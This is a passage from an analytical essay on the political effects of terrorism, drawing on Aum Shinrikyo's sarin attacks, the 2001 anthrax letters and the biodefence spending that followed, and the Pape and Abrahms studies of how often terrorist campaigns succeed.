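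Meanwhile Asahara had summoned his followers to a seminar on a remote southern island, where he said they would be safe from a coming disaster. About 1,000 people came, and many immediately became renunciates. The attack harmed nobody, but the seminar was one of the sect's best recruiting events, because Asahara could win converts by predicting a catastrophe without having a working weapon.

That autumn police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The police did not know that Aum was building a chemical weapons plant on the land, but the sect expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities. It revived the biological work in 1992, now concentrating on anthrax, which it released in Tokyo several times in 1993. Neighbours of one of its buildings complained about the smell. Police collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway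 attack two years later. Several members accidentally inhaled the anthrax and suffered no harm.

The most likely explanation for both failures is that Aum never had bacteria that could cause the harm it wanted. Bleek argues that the sect would probably have failed even with such bacteria, because it faced several other obstacles. Asahara instead concluded that the United States had exaggerated the danger of bioterrorism to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

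### Sarin at Matsumoto and in Tokyo

The chemical programme, in which Tsuchiya was the leading chemist, did produce a weapon that killed people. On the night of 27 June 1994, members of Aum released the nerve agent sarin in the central Japanese city of Matsumoto, near the lodgings of judges who were about to rule on a land dispute involving the sect. The judges fell ill but survived, and the court postponed its ruling. Seven people died soon after the attack and several hundred fell ill. An eighth, Sumiko Kono, never recovered and died in 2008. Police suspected her husband, who had reported the emergency, and newspapers treated him as the culprit for months.

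In December 1994 Aum used another nerve agent, VX, to kill a man in Osaka who Asahara believed was a police spy. On New Year's Day 1995, a national newspaper reported that investigators had found traces of sarin by-products near Aum's main compound, and the sect destroyed most of its stock. At the end of February, members abducted Kiyoshi Kariya, whose sister had fled the group, and he died in their custody. Evidence from the abduction led the police to Aum, and they prepared to search its buildings.

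Asahara and his aides expected the search and wanted to disrupt it. On the morning of 20 March 1995, five disciples released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains heading for Kasumigaseki, the station beneath the national ministries and police headquarters. Danzig and colleagues give the number of dead as 13, but it rose to 14 in 2020, when a woman severely disabled by the attack died. About 6,000 people needed treatment. Two days after the attack, some 2,500 police officers raided Aum's premises.

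The two sarin attacks killed 22 people in all. Ten conventional bombs in Madrid killed more than eight times as many.

### Why no power followed

Aum had once made a government give way without violence. In 1989 it applied to Tokyo's metropolitan government for recognition as a religious corporation, which would bring tax breaks and some legal protection from state interference. Officials refused after complaints from the parents of under-age renunciates. Followers then confronted the officials, wrote letters, demonstrated and threatened to sue the governor for delay, and in August 1989 the government granted the application. The demand was specific, the government lost little by granting it, and the harassment would clearly end once it did.

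The sarin attacks had none of these features. Aum made no public demand before or after them and denied responsibility for both, so the government had no demand it could meet to prevent further attacks. The attacks count as terrorism under most definitions because they struck civilians. But as far as anyone has established, the Tokyo attack was meant to distract the police rather than to send them a message.

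Nearly all of Aum's killings were meant to counter an immediate threat: a member who might talk, a lawyer with damaging evidence, a court ruling, a suspected spy, or a police search. Even complete success would only have returned the sect to its position before the threat arose, with another crime to hide. The Matsumoto attack did delay a judgment, but the Tokyo attack failed to stop the police search and ended any reluctance the authorities still had about moving against a registered religion.

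Aum could not have exploited the confusion either. Japan had more than 200,000 soldiers and at least as many police. Aum had perhaps 10,000 members, most of whom still lived ordinary lives and knew nothing of the weapons. It had planned to make about a thousand rifles and had finished one. It had appointed its own ministers, but it had no officials in the government's ministries and no allies in the armed forces. Killing officials in Kasumigaseki could not have made their surviving colleagues work for Asahara.

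Nobody corrected the plan, partly because of how the sect chose and treated its leaders. Disciples rose by enduring harsh religious training, so authority over the weapons went to devout people who were often poorly placed to judge the work. Danzig and colleagues think this hierarchy helped the programmes start quickly but then distorted them. Secrecy made matters worse by restricting the work to a small inner group, which kept out people with useful skills.

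Disagreement was also dangerous. After the murder of the Sakamoto family, Nakagawa became nervous and depressed, and Murai reported him. Asahara had him shut for a month in a cell barely large enough to lie down in, with videos of Asahara's sermons playing day and night. Nakagawa told Danzig's team that he came out trusting Asahara more. Other doubters were killed. Some bad news did get through, since the sect moved on from botulinum and anthrax when they harmed nobody. But it was easier to see that a poison had failed than that the plan to rule Japan could never work, and a disciple would have needed courage to point out the problem with the plan.

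Arrests ended the sect as a fighting organization. Police found Asahara in May 1995, hiding in a concealed space in an Aum building. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, between 80 and 90 percent of the members left. The police had been much slower before. They had found an Aum badge in Sakamoto's flat in 1989 but had still not charged anyone with his murder. Danzig and colleagues nevertheless conclude that sporadic police attention, or even the expectation of it, had seriously hampered the weapons work.

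### What a better weapon would have won

A rival explanation is that Aum failed because its weapons were poor. In *A retrospective look at chem bio terrorism* (Security Debrief, 2011), a review of the Danzig study, security specialist Steven Bucci argues that a slightly less crazy Aum could have done far more damage, and that luck and strange internal dynamics saved many lives. Good evidence supports this. Danzig and colleagues believe that Aum's chemical capability exceeded what it showed in the subway attack. They found that its purpose-built factory had never produced sarin, but Nakagawa thought mass production was only a few years away. With more time or a calmer leader, Aum might have killed thousands.

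That argument is about combat effectiveness. To see what a better weapon would have done for Aum politically, suppose the sect had secretly built up a reliable stockpile. It could then have used the stockpile in three ways.

Aum could have announced the stockpile and told the police to stay away. This was the most promising of the three options, because it relied on deterrence rather than compellence and the demand was easy to understand and obey. It might have worked to some extent, since a government that believed the threat would have hesitated before sending 2,500 officers through the gates. But the government would also have considered what Aum was likely to do if left alone. Suppose, using invented figures, that officials put the chance of a massacre at 60 percent if they raided the sect and 50 percent if they did not. Holding back would then reduce the danger by only 10 percentage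 points, and it would let a sect that regarded murder as a favour go on making nerve agent within reach of Tokyo. A larger stockpile would have increased the possible death toll without making Asahara's promise not to attack if left alone any more believable. Even if the bluff had worked, Aum would have won only freedom from police interference and would still have been far from governing Japan.

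Aum could have struck the centre of government without warning. An attack that killed the cabinet and thousands of officials would have thrown Japan into a terrible crisis, but it would have left the army, the 47 prefectural governments and the American forces stationed in the country in place. Even if it had killed a million people, the survivors would have outnumbered Aum's members by more than 10,000 to one, and hardly any of them would have had a reason to obey the sect. Asahara might have hoped that the attack would set off the war he had predicted, perhaps because people would blame the United States. A misunderstanding on that scale is conceivable, but the police already suspected Aum in March 1995, and a much deadlier attack would have brought a much larger investigation.

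Aum could also have killed for the sake of killing, and Bucci's point is strongest in this case. After 1990 Asahara wanted a catastrophe as well as political power, and he taught that people outside his sect were not worth saving. A more powerful weapon would have brought him closer to catastrophe without anyone's cooperation. So the poor quality of the weapons explains much of why so few people died, but little of why Aum never came to govern.

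These are guesses about events that never happened, and one strange sect is weak evidence for a general rule. Abrahms counts Aum as just another failure in his tally of what terrorist groups achieved.

### After the attack

Within weeks, Japan's parliament banned making or possessing sarin. The courts revoked Aum's status as a religious corporation, the Supreme Court upheld the decision in January 1996, and the sect went bankrupt. The government also tried to ban the sect under a 1952 law against subversive organizations, but in 1997 an independent commission refused because it did not think Aum was still dangerous enough. Parliament responded in 1999 with a law that lets the state monitor any group that has committed indiscriminate mass murder. The Asahi Shimbun's *Aum successor accused of hiding assets to avoid paying redress* (2024) notes that the law's drafters had Aum in mind.

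Courts convicted about 190 members and sentenced 13 of them to death. Police caught the last three fugitives in 2012, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Aum Shinrikyo*. Japan hanged all 13 in July 2018, including Asahara, Endo, Tsuchiya and Nakagawa. A man had stabbed Murai to death in front of television cameras in April 1995.

Three successor groups remain, and Aleph is the main one. Joyu, who was Aum's spokesman in 1995, leads a second, Hikari no Wa, which broke away in 2007 and says it has rejected Asahara. A third formed around Yamada, a former Aleph member. A police leaflet, *オウム真理教の実態* (山形警察署, 2025), lists about 1,600 followers and 30 sites for the three groups combined as of January 2025.

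The state still watches them closely. On 2 November 2026, Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency asked for a ninth renewal of its surveillance powers, which expire at the end of January 2027. 日本時事新聞's *公安調査庁、オウム真理教の観察処分の更新を請求* (2026) reports that the agency had carried out 106 inspections since the previous renewal in January 2024. The agency now also wants the groups to explain how they collect money. For six months from 21 September 2026, Aleph also may not accept donations or use some of its properties.

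Money is a large part of the dispute, because Aleph owes compensation to Aum's victims. The agency estimated that Aleph had failed to report about ¥700 million in assets held by companies linked to it, according to The Yomiuri Shimbun's *Aleph, Aum Supreme Truth Cult's Successor, Fails to Report ¥700 Million* (2025). The dispute is also about who leads the group. In July 2025 the agency named Asahara's second son as Aleph's real leader, according to The Japan Times' *Son of executed Aum Shinrikyo founder identified as Aleph leader* (2025). The son denies ever being a member and has sued the government over an attempted inspection of his home, according to Jiji Press' *Ex-Aum Leader's 2nd Son Seeks Damages from Govt* (2026). In September 2026 the commission that rules on the agency's requests sided with the agency and found that he was an officer of the group.

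The agency argues that all three groups remain under Asahara's influence and keep teachings that encourage killing. Its powers over them depend on that claim, so it has an interest in making it. But the commission has agreed at every renewal, and its January 2024 statement, 公安審査委員会's *談話* (2024), cites organized obstruction of inspections as well as doctrine. No court has found that any of the successor groups has tried to build a weapon.

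Aum had its widest political effect on governments it had never tried to influence. In the United States, several senior public figures and political scientists came to predict that terrorists would cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon within five or ten years, according to *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019). No such attack came in that time, but the fear of one shaped how Americans understood the next biological attack, which was carried out through the mail.

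## The 2001 anthrax letters and the policies that followed

The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 were the kind of biological attack that American officials had begun to fear. They killed five people, about a third as many as Aum's sarin attack on the Tokyo subway. They also contributed to much larger changes in government policy than anything Aum achieved, though the attacker is known to have wanted hardly any of them.

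### Two mailings

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after al-Qaeda's hijackings, officials announced that Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a tabloid publisher in Florida, had anthrax. He died the next day. Investigators later traced the letters to a mailbox in Princeton, New Jersey, where someone had posted them in two batches. The known letters in the first batch, postmarked 18 September, went to the NBC newsreader Tom Brokaw and the *New York Post*. The second batch, postmarked 9 October, went to two Democratic senators, Majority Leader Tom Daschle and Judiciary Committee chairman Patrick Leahy. Another letter probably reached Stevens's employer, but nobody found it.

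According to the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010), at least 22 people caught anthrax, 11 of them by inhaling it, and five of those died. The four who died after Stevens were two postal workers in Washington, a hospital employee in New York and a 94-year-old woman in Connecticut, whose mail had probably picked up spores from another letter. None of the people named on the envelopes fell ill. About 10,000 more people took antibiotics as a precaution. The main Washington sorting centre stayed closed for more than two years and the one in New Jersey for more than three.

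All four recovered letters bore the date of the hijackings and the phrases "Death to America", "Death to Israel" and "Allah is great". The first two also included advice to take penicillin, which was misspelled. That advice is hard to reconcile with an aim of killing as many people as possible. The two to the senators included the question "Are you afraid?" None of the letters named a group or made a demand, so a government willing to make concessions would not have known which ones to make.

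People immediately suspected al-Qaeda. Mauroni, who was a Pentagon analyst at the time, recalls in *Twenty-Five Years After Amerithrax* (2026) that people there assumed al-Qaeda was responsible because it had attacked only a month earlier. Others suspected Iraq. In late October ABC News incorrectly reported that the powder contained an additive associated with Iraq's weapons programme. By mid-December the White House spokesman was saying that the source looked increasingly domestic.

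### The case against Bruce Ivins

The FBI first pursued Steven Hatfill, a former researcher at the Army's infectious-disease laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Its interest in him became public in August 2002. The FBI eventually cleared him, and in 2008 the government agreed to a settlement worth $5.8 million. By then agents had turned to Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory. He killed himself in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to charge him, so no court tested the evidence. Ivins had denied involvement, and his family and some friends continued to insist that he was innocent, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal.

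In 2010 the Department of Justice concluded that Ivins had acted alone. Genetic tests had traced the anthrax to a flask he had created and maintained. Just before each mailing, he had worked unusually long hours alone in the laboratory at night, and he could not explain why. He had a habit of driving long distances to mail packages under false names, and the Princeton mailbox was outside the offices of a sorority he had been obsessed with since college. Investigators also said they had ruled out everyone else with access to the flask.

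The genetic evidence mattered most because it reduced a very large pool of suspects to a small one, but outside scientists have criticised it. The FBI asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the evidence. The council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found that science alone could not establish where the anthrax came from. The genetic results were consistent with an origin in Ivins's flask but did not prove it, because some of the same mutations might have arisen independently elsewhere, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility.

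The committee also found no scientific basis for estimating how much time or skill the attacker had needed. This weakens the case, because the Justice Department had used both to eliminate other suspects. The committee asked for a fuller review of samples from an overseas site where a terrorist group had allegedly run an anthrax programme. Tests there had given inconsistent signs of DNA from the same strain, but nobody had managed to grow any of the bacteria.

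*Anthrax* (2014), a report by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office, was somewhat less critical. It judged that the FBI's contractors had generally validated their genetic tests, but without a common framework for doing so. One test had a false negative rate of 43 percent, according to Scientific American's *FBI's 2001 Anthrax Attack Probe Was Seriously Flawed*. A test that misses a marker this often can wrongly clear a sample, so the flaw mainly affects whether investigators were right to rule out other sources.

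Neither review took a position on Ivins's guilt. The Associated Press's *GAO Says FBI's Anthrax Investigation Was Flawed* (2014) described a continuing debate among experts, including many of his former colleagues, over whether he could have made and mailed the letters. He remains the most likely culprit, because the evidence against him goes beyond genetics and nobody has made a better case against anyone else. Whether he was guilty matters a lot for understanding what the attacker wanted, but it makes no difference to most of the political consequences, since officials in 2001 and 2002 were reacting to an unknown attacker.

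### Separating the letters from September 11

The letters arrived so soon after the hijackings that the effects of the two are hard to separate. Montalvo had a control group for the Madrid bombings, but no group of Americans experienced September 11 without the letters. The remaining evidence is weaker: whether the policy came before or after the letters, whether it makes sense as a response to hijacked aircraft, and what the government was already doing.

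The timing makes it very unlikely that the anthrax letters prompted the USA PATRIOT Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers. The Bush administration had a draft ready by 19 September. The Senate passed its version 96 to 1 on 11 October, and the House passed its own the next day. The FBI recovered the first letter on 12 October, and Daschle's office opened its letter on the 15th. People already knew that Stevens had died of anthrax, but few yet saw his death as part of an attack.

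Bush signed the Patriot Act on 26 October, after a second Senate vote of 98 to 1. By then contamination had driven many members of Congress and their staff out of their offices, so fewer people may have read the final text closely. Leahy and Daschle were both handling the bill when the attacker mailed them anthrax, which has encouraged speculation that the aim was to frighten them into passing it. But both had voted for it before the letters were opened, and the letters did not mention it. The act would almost certainly have passed in much the same form without the letters.

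### Money for biodefence

The letters had a much stronger effect on spending. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation counted $1.3 billion in federal funding for preventing and defending against biological weapons in fiscal year 2001, which ended on 30 September, and almost $5 billion the following year. The health department's portion rose from $324 million to nearly $3 billion. The Postal Service received $762 million over the two years and nothing in the next two, which is hard to explain except by the letters.

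Some of the growth would have happened anyway. According to a University of Pittsburgh lecture, Congress had authorised more than $500 million for bioterrorism preparedness before the attacks, and September 11 made the government more willing to fund almost anything connected with terrorism. Nobody can say how much of the growth the letters caused. But the anthrax attack gave the government a particular reason to multiply its spending on vaccines and antibiotics, which hijackers with knives had not.

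The largest totals for biodefence spending include money that also served other purposes. Sell and Watson (2013), in *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, put civilian biodefence funding from 2001 to 2014 at $78.8 billion, including the amount proposed for 2014. Only $13.9 billion was for programmes solely for biodefence. The rest also supported work such as hospital preparedness and basic research on infectious disease, some of which the country would have funded anyway.

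Project BioShield, which Congress created in 2004, belonged to the narrower category. Companies had little reason to develop an anthrax treatment that only a government would buy, and perhaps only after an attack. BioShield lets the health department promise to buy a product that may need up to ten more years of development, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Project BioShield Act*. Congress set aside $5.6 billion for the first ten years, but by 2011 it had removed more than a quarter of that, partly to fund other research and work on pandemic influenza, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield*.

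BioShield also covers chemical, radiological and nuclear threats, so the anthrax letters cannot have been its only cause, but its early priorities reflected them. Its first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to a small company called VaxGen for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen struggled to produce the vaccine, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006.

A quarter of a century later, anthrax accounts for only a small part of the money the federal health department says it needs for medicines, vaccines and related work against health emergencies. The *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026), from ASPR, the department's emergency-preparedness agency, reports $6.7 billion for this work in fiscal year 2025 and estimates that the department needs $66.9 billion over the five years to 2029. Anthrax makes up $1.4 billion of that estimate, or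 about 2 percent, and pandemic influenza is the largest single threat in the plan. CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump* reports that if funding stays flat, the department will get $20 billion over the last three of those years instead of the $53.5 billion it says it needs.

BioShield still exists. ASPR (2026) lists $850 million for it in fiscal year 2026, and ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request Highlights* shows a proposed cut to $725 million for fiscal year 2027. These figures are not comparable with Sell and Watson's, which covered nine departments and agencies but left out programmes aimed only at pandemic flu. In *Budget Reform for Biodefense*, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense has urged the White House to draw up a single biodefence budget for the whole government.

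The spending boom also gave many more people access to dangerous pathogens, which was probably not what its supporters intended. In 2008 the microbiologist Richard Ebright estimated that the number of institutions and people with access to live, virulent bioweapons agents had grown 20- to 30-fold, to about 400 institutions and 15,000 people. In Scientific American's *Postal Anthrax Aftermath*, he called each a potential source of another attack like the one in 2001. If Ivins sent the letters, the attacker was a biodefence insider, and the US response gave thousands more people similar access.

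Ebright was a critic of the programme, and his estimate does not show how much the danger grew. A 2002 law tightened the controls on laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens, and a government research director told the same magazine that the spending had left the country much better off. Nobody has repeated the attack. But the risk Ebright described is real. David Malet was a junior aide in Daschle's office when the letter arrived and later became a political scientist. He regards the attack as an unintended consequence of biological weapons research, according to American University's *20 Years Later, A Survivor and Scholar Reflects on Amerithrax*.

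### Smallpox and the war in Iraq

In December 2002 President George W. Bush announced that the military would vaccinate about half a million personnel against smallpox, and that a similar number of health workers could volunteer for the vaccine. Smallpox had been extinct in the wild since the late 1970s, and the letters had not involved it. Officials feared that Iraq or another state had secretly kept the virus and might use it or pass it to terrorists.

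The letters made that fear more credible, but it predated them. In June 2001, former senior officials took part in Dark Winter, an exercise that simulated a smallpox attack on the United States. The timing of the announcement, three months before the invasion of Iraq, suggests that the coming war mattered at least as much as the letters. The letters were probably one of several causes.

The military carried out its part of the plan, but only about 40,000 civilians took the vaccine. It can have serious side effects, and Sell and Watson list $42 million for smallpox compensation. The invasion then turned up no smallpox, which removed much of the reason to volunteer. Preparations for smallpox have continued anyway. In its current five-year plan, ASPR estimates that they need $2.26 billion, more than for anthrax, even though no terrorist is known to have used the smallpox virus.

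The case for invading Iraq drew on the letters more openly. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, held up a small vial at the UN Security Council and reminded his audience that less than a teaspoon of dry anthrax had shut down the Senate. He needed to show only that Iraq had anthrax and that a little of it could do great harm, and Americans had recently seen evidence of that harm. He did not claim that Iraq had sent the letters. According to Brandeis University's *Fear of White Powder*, Jeanne Guillemin, a sociologist who wrote a history of the attack, thought the White House had masterfully used the threat of biological weapons to justify the war.

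The letters helped the administration argue for war with Iraq, but the war would probably have happened without them. Removing Saddam Hussein had been official American policy since 1998, and senior officials were discussing an attack on Iraq within days of September 11, before anyone knew about the letters. The administration also relied on claims about nuclear weapons and links to al-Qaeda. Without the letters, Powell would have lost his most vivid example, and some members of Congress and the public might have been harder to persuade. The war would have been much less likely without the September 11 attacks.

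### What the attacker may have wanted

If the Department of Justice is right about the motive, the attacker got something he wanted. In the summer of 2001, the anthrax vaccine that Ivins was helping to rescue kept failing its potency tests, and in early September he wrote to a former colleague that the laboratory was down to its last approved batch. Critics blamed the vaccine for illnesses among veterans of the 1991 Gulf War, and his managers were thinking of moving him to work on another disease. After the letters, in the department's words, "his program was suddenly rejuvenated". Regulators approved the vaccine within months, although it did not meet the original potency standards, and Ivins later received an award for his work.

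Keeping a government vaccine programme alive is a political goal, though a small one, because it concerns what a government does. On this account, an attacker with a biological weapon achieved a political goal, and at least one of the attack's results was intended.

The department inferred the motive largely from emails and statements that show a man under strain at work, which is weak evidence because many people under similar strain never attack anyone. The link between the letters and the vaccine's approval is also uncertain. After September 11 the Pentagon was preparing to send troops to places where it feared biological weapons, so it would have wanted the vaccine even without the letters.

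If the attacker had other motives, more of the consequences would have been intentional. Investigators looked for companies that might have staged the attack for profit, but could not tie any to it. Someone who thought the country was neglecting the danger of bioterrorism would have welcomed the whole increase in biodefence spending, not just the revival of one vaccine. The letters could be read that way, since they named the disease and recommended a drug. But no evidence suggests that the attacker was hoping for a smallpox campaign or a war in Iraq.

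On the Justice Department's theory, the attacks achieved their aim of saving one vaccine programme, but this was tiny compared with their other effects. The government reorganised a large part of its medical research around biological threats and closed two major mail centres for years. Some of the unplanned effects were also bad for Ivins, the supposed attacker. The FBI and its partners spent more than 600,000 hours on the case and helped to create a new field, microbial forensics, whose methods led them to his flask. The newer type of anthrax vaccine, on which Ivins had also worked, attracted the huge VaxGen contract but still failed.

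### Causing change and directing it

An attack causes a political change if the change would not have happened without it. An attacker directs the change if a different aim would have produced a different result. At Budyonnovsk, Basayev both caused and directed a political change, at least for a few months. He demanded a ceasefire and talks and got them. If he had asked only for money and an aircraft, Chernomyrdin would presumably have offered those instead.

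The anthrax letters fail the second test for almost every policy that followed. If the attacker had really wanted American troops out of the Middle East, as the slogans implied, or less government spending on biological research, the same letters would still have led to the same growth in biodefence and given Powell the same example. Officials, legislators and scientists decided what the attack would lead to, and many of them had wanted more biodefence or a war with Iraq before the attack.

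The vaccine may be a partial exception. If Ivins was the attacker, he got what he wanted without asking for it, because he knew as an insider what frightened officials would buy. This kind of influence avoids some of the difficulties of coercion, but it works only if the frightened target has its own reasons to do what the attacker wants. It also depended on officials not knowing who the attacker was. If they had traced the anthrax to Ivins's flask in 2001, they would have been more likely to close his laboratory than to rescue his vaccine.

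## Counting successes and failures, 2003 to 2012

Between 2003 and 2012, several political scientists tried to determine what terrorism achieves by counting outcomes across many groups. The success rates they reported ranged from more than half to almost zero, and much of the gap comes from which groups they counted and how they defined success.

### Eleven suicide campaigns

In *The Strategic Logic of Suicide Terrorism*, Pape (2003) searched the world's news media for every suicide attack between 1980 and 2001 and found 188. All but nine belonged to an organised campaign with a stated political goal. Eleven of the 16 campaigns had ended, and six of those 11 coincided with a significant change of policy in the attackers' favour. Pape thought this rate was high because he estimated that military and economic coercion between states works less than a third of the time. He counted attacks on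 soldiers as well as civilians as terrorism if the attacker was not a national government and aimed to frighten an audience.

The six gains were very unequal. The United States and France left Lebanon altogether. Israel withdrew from part of Lebanon in 1985, from part of Gaza in 1994 and from some West Bank towns in 1995. Sri Lanka opened negotiations with the separatist Tamil Tigers, but the talks failed. In 1997 Israel released Sheikh Ahmed Yassin, the spiritual leader of the Palestinian Islamist movement Hamas, but Pape himself explains that it did so to recover agents whom Jordan had caught trying to assassinate another Hamas leader. Counting only territorial gains gives four successes out of 11, and counting only demands that were met in full gives one.

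Pape looks especially closely at Gaza. Under the Oslo Accords of September 1993, Israel had promised to pull its forces out of Gaza and the town of Jericho by 13 April 1994. In early April negotiators were still arguing over the size of the Palestinian police force and over who could prosecute certain crimes. Hamas suicide bombings on 6 and 13 April killed 15 people. On the day of the second bombing, Prime Minister Yitzhak Rabin said that Israel's only response was to speed up the negotiations. On 18 April the Israeli parliament voted to withdraw, in effect accepting the Palestinian position on both disputes, and the troops began to leave on 4 May.

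But Israel had already agreed to withdraw. Hamas had also announced the bombings as revenge for a massacre in Hebron, where an Israeli settler had killed 29 Palestinians, not as a way to speed up the withdrawal. Pape answers that Israel kept missing its deadlines and might have continued to. Even if he is right, the bombings changed only the timing and some terms of a withdrawal that other pressures had produced.

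This loose standard suits Pape's question, which was why suicide attacks were spreading. Other groups would copy the tactic if they could reasonably believe it worked, whether or not it had. He also argues that it might work because nobody can deter a bomber who is ready to die, so each attack makes the threat of another more believable. And the groups he studied often suspended their attacks after a concession, which gave governments some reason to think that conceding would bring relief.

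Pape's table also lists how many people each campaign killed, which allows a rough check on whether deadlier campaigns gained more. The six campaigns that gained something killed 125 people on average, and the five that gained nothing killed 177. The medians were in the opposite order, at about 80 and 58. The deadliest campaign killed 629 people and gained nothing, while the Hamas campaign of April 1994 killed 15 and gained something. Eleven campaigns are too few to rule out a relationship, but there is no sign of a strong one.

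Pape pointed out that most of the gains were modest and that governments could reverse them. He expected more ambitious campaigns to fail, because states will bear heavy losses to protect their security or wealth. According to the politics website E-IR, his 2005 book raised the count to seven successes in 13 campaigns.

### Twenty-eight groups and forty-two objectives

Abrahms thought Pape had mistaken tactical victories for strategic ones. Ten of the 11 campaigns were against only three countries, and six were against Israel. Pape had counted the withdrawals from Gaza and the West Bank as separate victories, although the number of Israeli settlers rose by 167 percent in the same period. He had also counted Yassin's release as a victory, although Israel imprisoned or assassinated hundreds of other Palestinian militants during those years.

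The complaint about settlers is a little unfair, because Pape does mention that Israeli settlement almost doubled. Pape and Abrahms mainly disagree about what counts as success. For Pape, it is enough that a government moved towards the attackers' goal, while Abrahms requires that the attackers reached it.

In his own 2006 study, Abrahms examined all 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organizations since 2001. Using an official list kept him from choosing groups for their famous victories. The groups had been active since 1978 on average, so most had had plenty of time to succeed. He identified 42 objectives from standard reference descriptions of the groups, assuming that groups generally want what they say they want.

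Abrahms then scored each objective as a total, partial or limited success, or as no success. He counted total and partial successes as successes, and judged a group to have failed only if it had made no noticeable progress. He chose rules that would make terrorism look more successful. A success counted even if it came before 2001, and a backlash counted against a group only if it kept the group from its goal. He judged al-Qaeda's affiliates only on their national struggles, not on whether they had broken America's ties with Israel.

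Even so, the groups achieved three of their 42 objectives, or 7 percent. Adding the four limited successes raises the figure to 17 percent. Abrahms compares this with economic sanctions, which many people consider weak but which one leading study found to work 34 percent of the time.

An obvious objection is that states, which impose sanctions, are much stronger than terrorist groups. Abrahms replies that anyone who says this has conceded his point, because it means terrorist groups are unlikely to compel anything. That is a fair warning to would-be terrorists. But for judging what a much more capable attacker could do, it matters a great deal whether these groups failed because they were weak or because of how they fought.

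Groups succeeded far more often when their objectives concerned territory. They achieved three of the eight territorial objectives: Hezbollah's two in Lebanon, and the Tamil Tigers' objective of a separate state, which Abrahms scores as a partial success. They achieved none of the maximalist objectives. Abrahms writes that coercion failed in all 22 maximalist cases, but his table lists 25, including three limited successes that he leaves out of the total.

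Abrahms puts more weight on whom the groups attacked. A RAND database of incidents told him whether each group had struck civilians more often than military and diplomatic targets, a category in which he includes the police. Groups that mainly attacked civilians achieved none of their objectives, whatever those were. His table gives each objective's type, main target and outcome separately, and a recount that combines them gives these successes:

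| Main target | Territorial aims | Maximalist aims | Other aims | All aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian (19 groups) | 0 of 3 | 0 of 18 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 28 |
| Military or diplomatic (9 groups) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 14 |

The "other" aims are ones that Abrahms calls idiosyncratic, such as ending an alliance between two countries or eliminating a rival militia.

The same table also explains much of Abrahms's disagreement with Pape. Only four groups fought Pape's 11 completed campaigns: Hezbollah, the Tamil Tigers, Hamas and the Kurdistan Workers' Party. Abrahms credits those groups with three successes in eight objectives, a success rate of 38 percent, compared with Pape's 55 percent. The other 24 groups achieved none of their 34 objectives. The two men disagree about Hamas, which won something in three of its four campaigns by Pape's count but achieved neither of its objectives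 by Abrahms's. But most of the gap between 55 percent and Abrahms's overall rate of 7 percent comes from groups that Pape never counted, many of which wanted a revolution or the end of a state. The two largely agree about those aims, since Pape also expected ambitious campaigns to fail.

### How much a zero can prove

Twenty-eight failures in 28 attempts sounds conclusive, but a run of failures is also what a low success rate usually produces. Suppose that each objective had the same chance p of success and that the outcomes were independent. The probability of seeing no successes at all would be

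(1 − p)^28

If the true success rate were 5 percent, 28 failures in a row would happen 24 percent of the time. If it were 10 percent, they would happen about 5 percent of the time, which is the usual threshold for calling a result unlikely. So the absence of successes is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 10 percent, but not with the 21 percent that the other groups achieved. At that rate, 28 straight failures would happen about once in 850 tries.

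The outcomes were not independent, though. Al-Qaeda accounts for four of the 28 objectives, and a single American decision to pull back from the Middle East might have achieved several of these. Five groups wanted to destroy Israel, so all five fail as long as Israel survives. Two Egyptian groups wanted an Islamic state in Egypt. If each of the 19 groups counts as one attempt, the upper limit rises to about 15 percent, but this still treats the outcomes of the five groups that wanted to destroy Israel as independent.

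The zero also depends on how Abrahms classified the groups. He compares the number of attacks rather than victims, so the Real Irish Republican Army counts as mainly attacking military targets, although its 1998 bomb in Omagh killed 29 civilians. The Tamil Tigers also killed many civilians. Reclassifying only the Tigers as mainly attacking civilians would change 0 of 28 to 1 of 29.

The totals overstate the evidence that targets matter more than aims. If the choice of target made no difference, there would still be about a 3 percent chance that all three successes fell among the 14 objectives of the military-focused groups. But those groups were also much more likely to want territory, which is easier to concede. Among the eight territorial objectives alone, the same chance is about 18 percent. Hezbollah also accounts for two of the three successes. The 2006 data show clearly that groups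 on the State Department's list seldom got what they wanted, but they are only weak evidence that attacking civilians was the reason.

### More campaigns

Abrahms returned to the question in 2012 with a study of 125 violent campaigns. The lecture *Is Terrorism Effective?* describes the study's design and results but counts 124 campaigns. In a campaign, a group seeking a political concession carried out several attacks that killed at least one person from the target country. Abrahms called it a guerrilla campaign if the group mainly attacked security forces and a terrorist campaign if it mainly attacked civilians. A group succeeded if it won even partial compliance with one of its demands.

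By this low standard, 37 campaigns succeeded, or 30 percent. They included 36 of the 60 guerrilla campaigns (60 percent) but only one of the 64 terrorist campaigns, the Madrid bombings. An easier test should have raised both success rates. The rate for guerrilla campaigns was far higher than the 21 percent reported in 2006, but the rate for terrorist campaigns stayed close to zero. The same calculation as before, with the same warning about independence, gives a highest plausible rate of about 7 percent for terrorist campaigns.

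Abrahms also used the larger sample to test whether the groups that attacked civilians were simply weaker. Groups with many members succeeded 29 percent of the time and groups with few members 30 percent. Groups that ran both kinds of campaign succeeded in 31 of their 46 guerrilla campaigns and in none of their ten terrorist campaigns, although their leaders, money and skills were much the same in both. The terrorist campaigns tended to kill more people than the guerrilla campaigns, so they did not fail because they killed too few.

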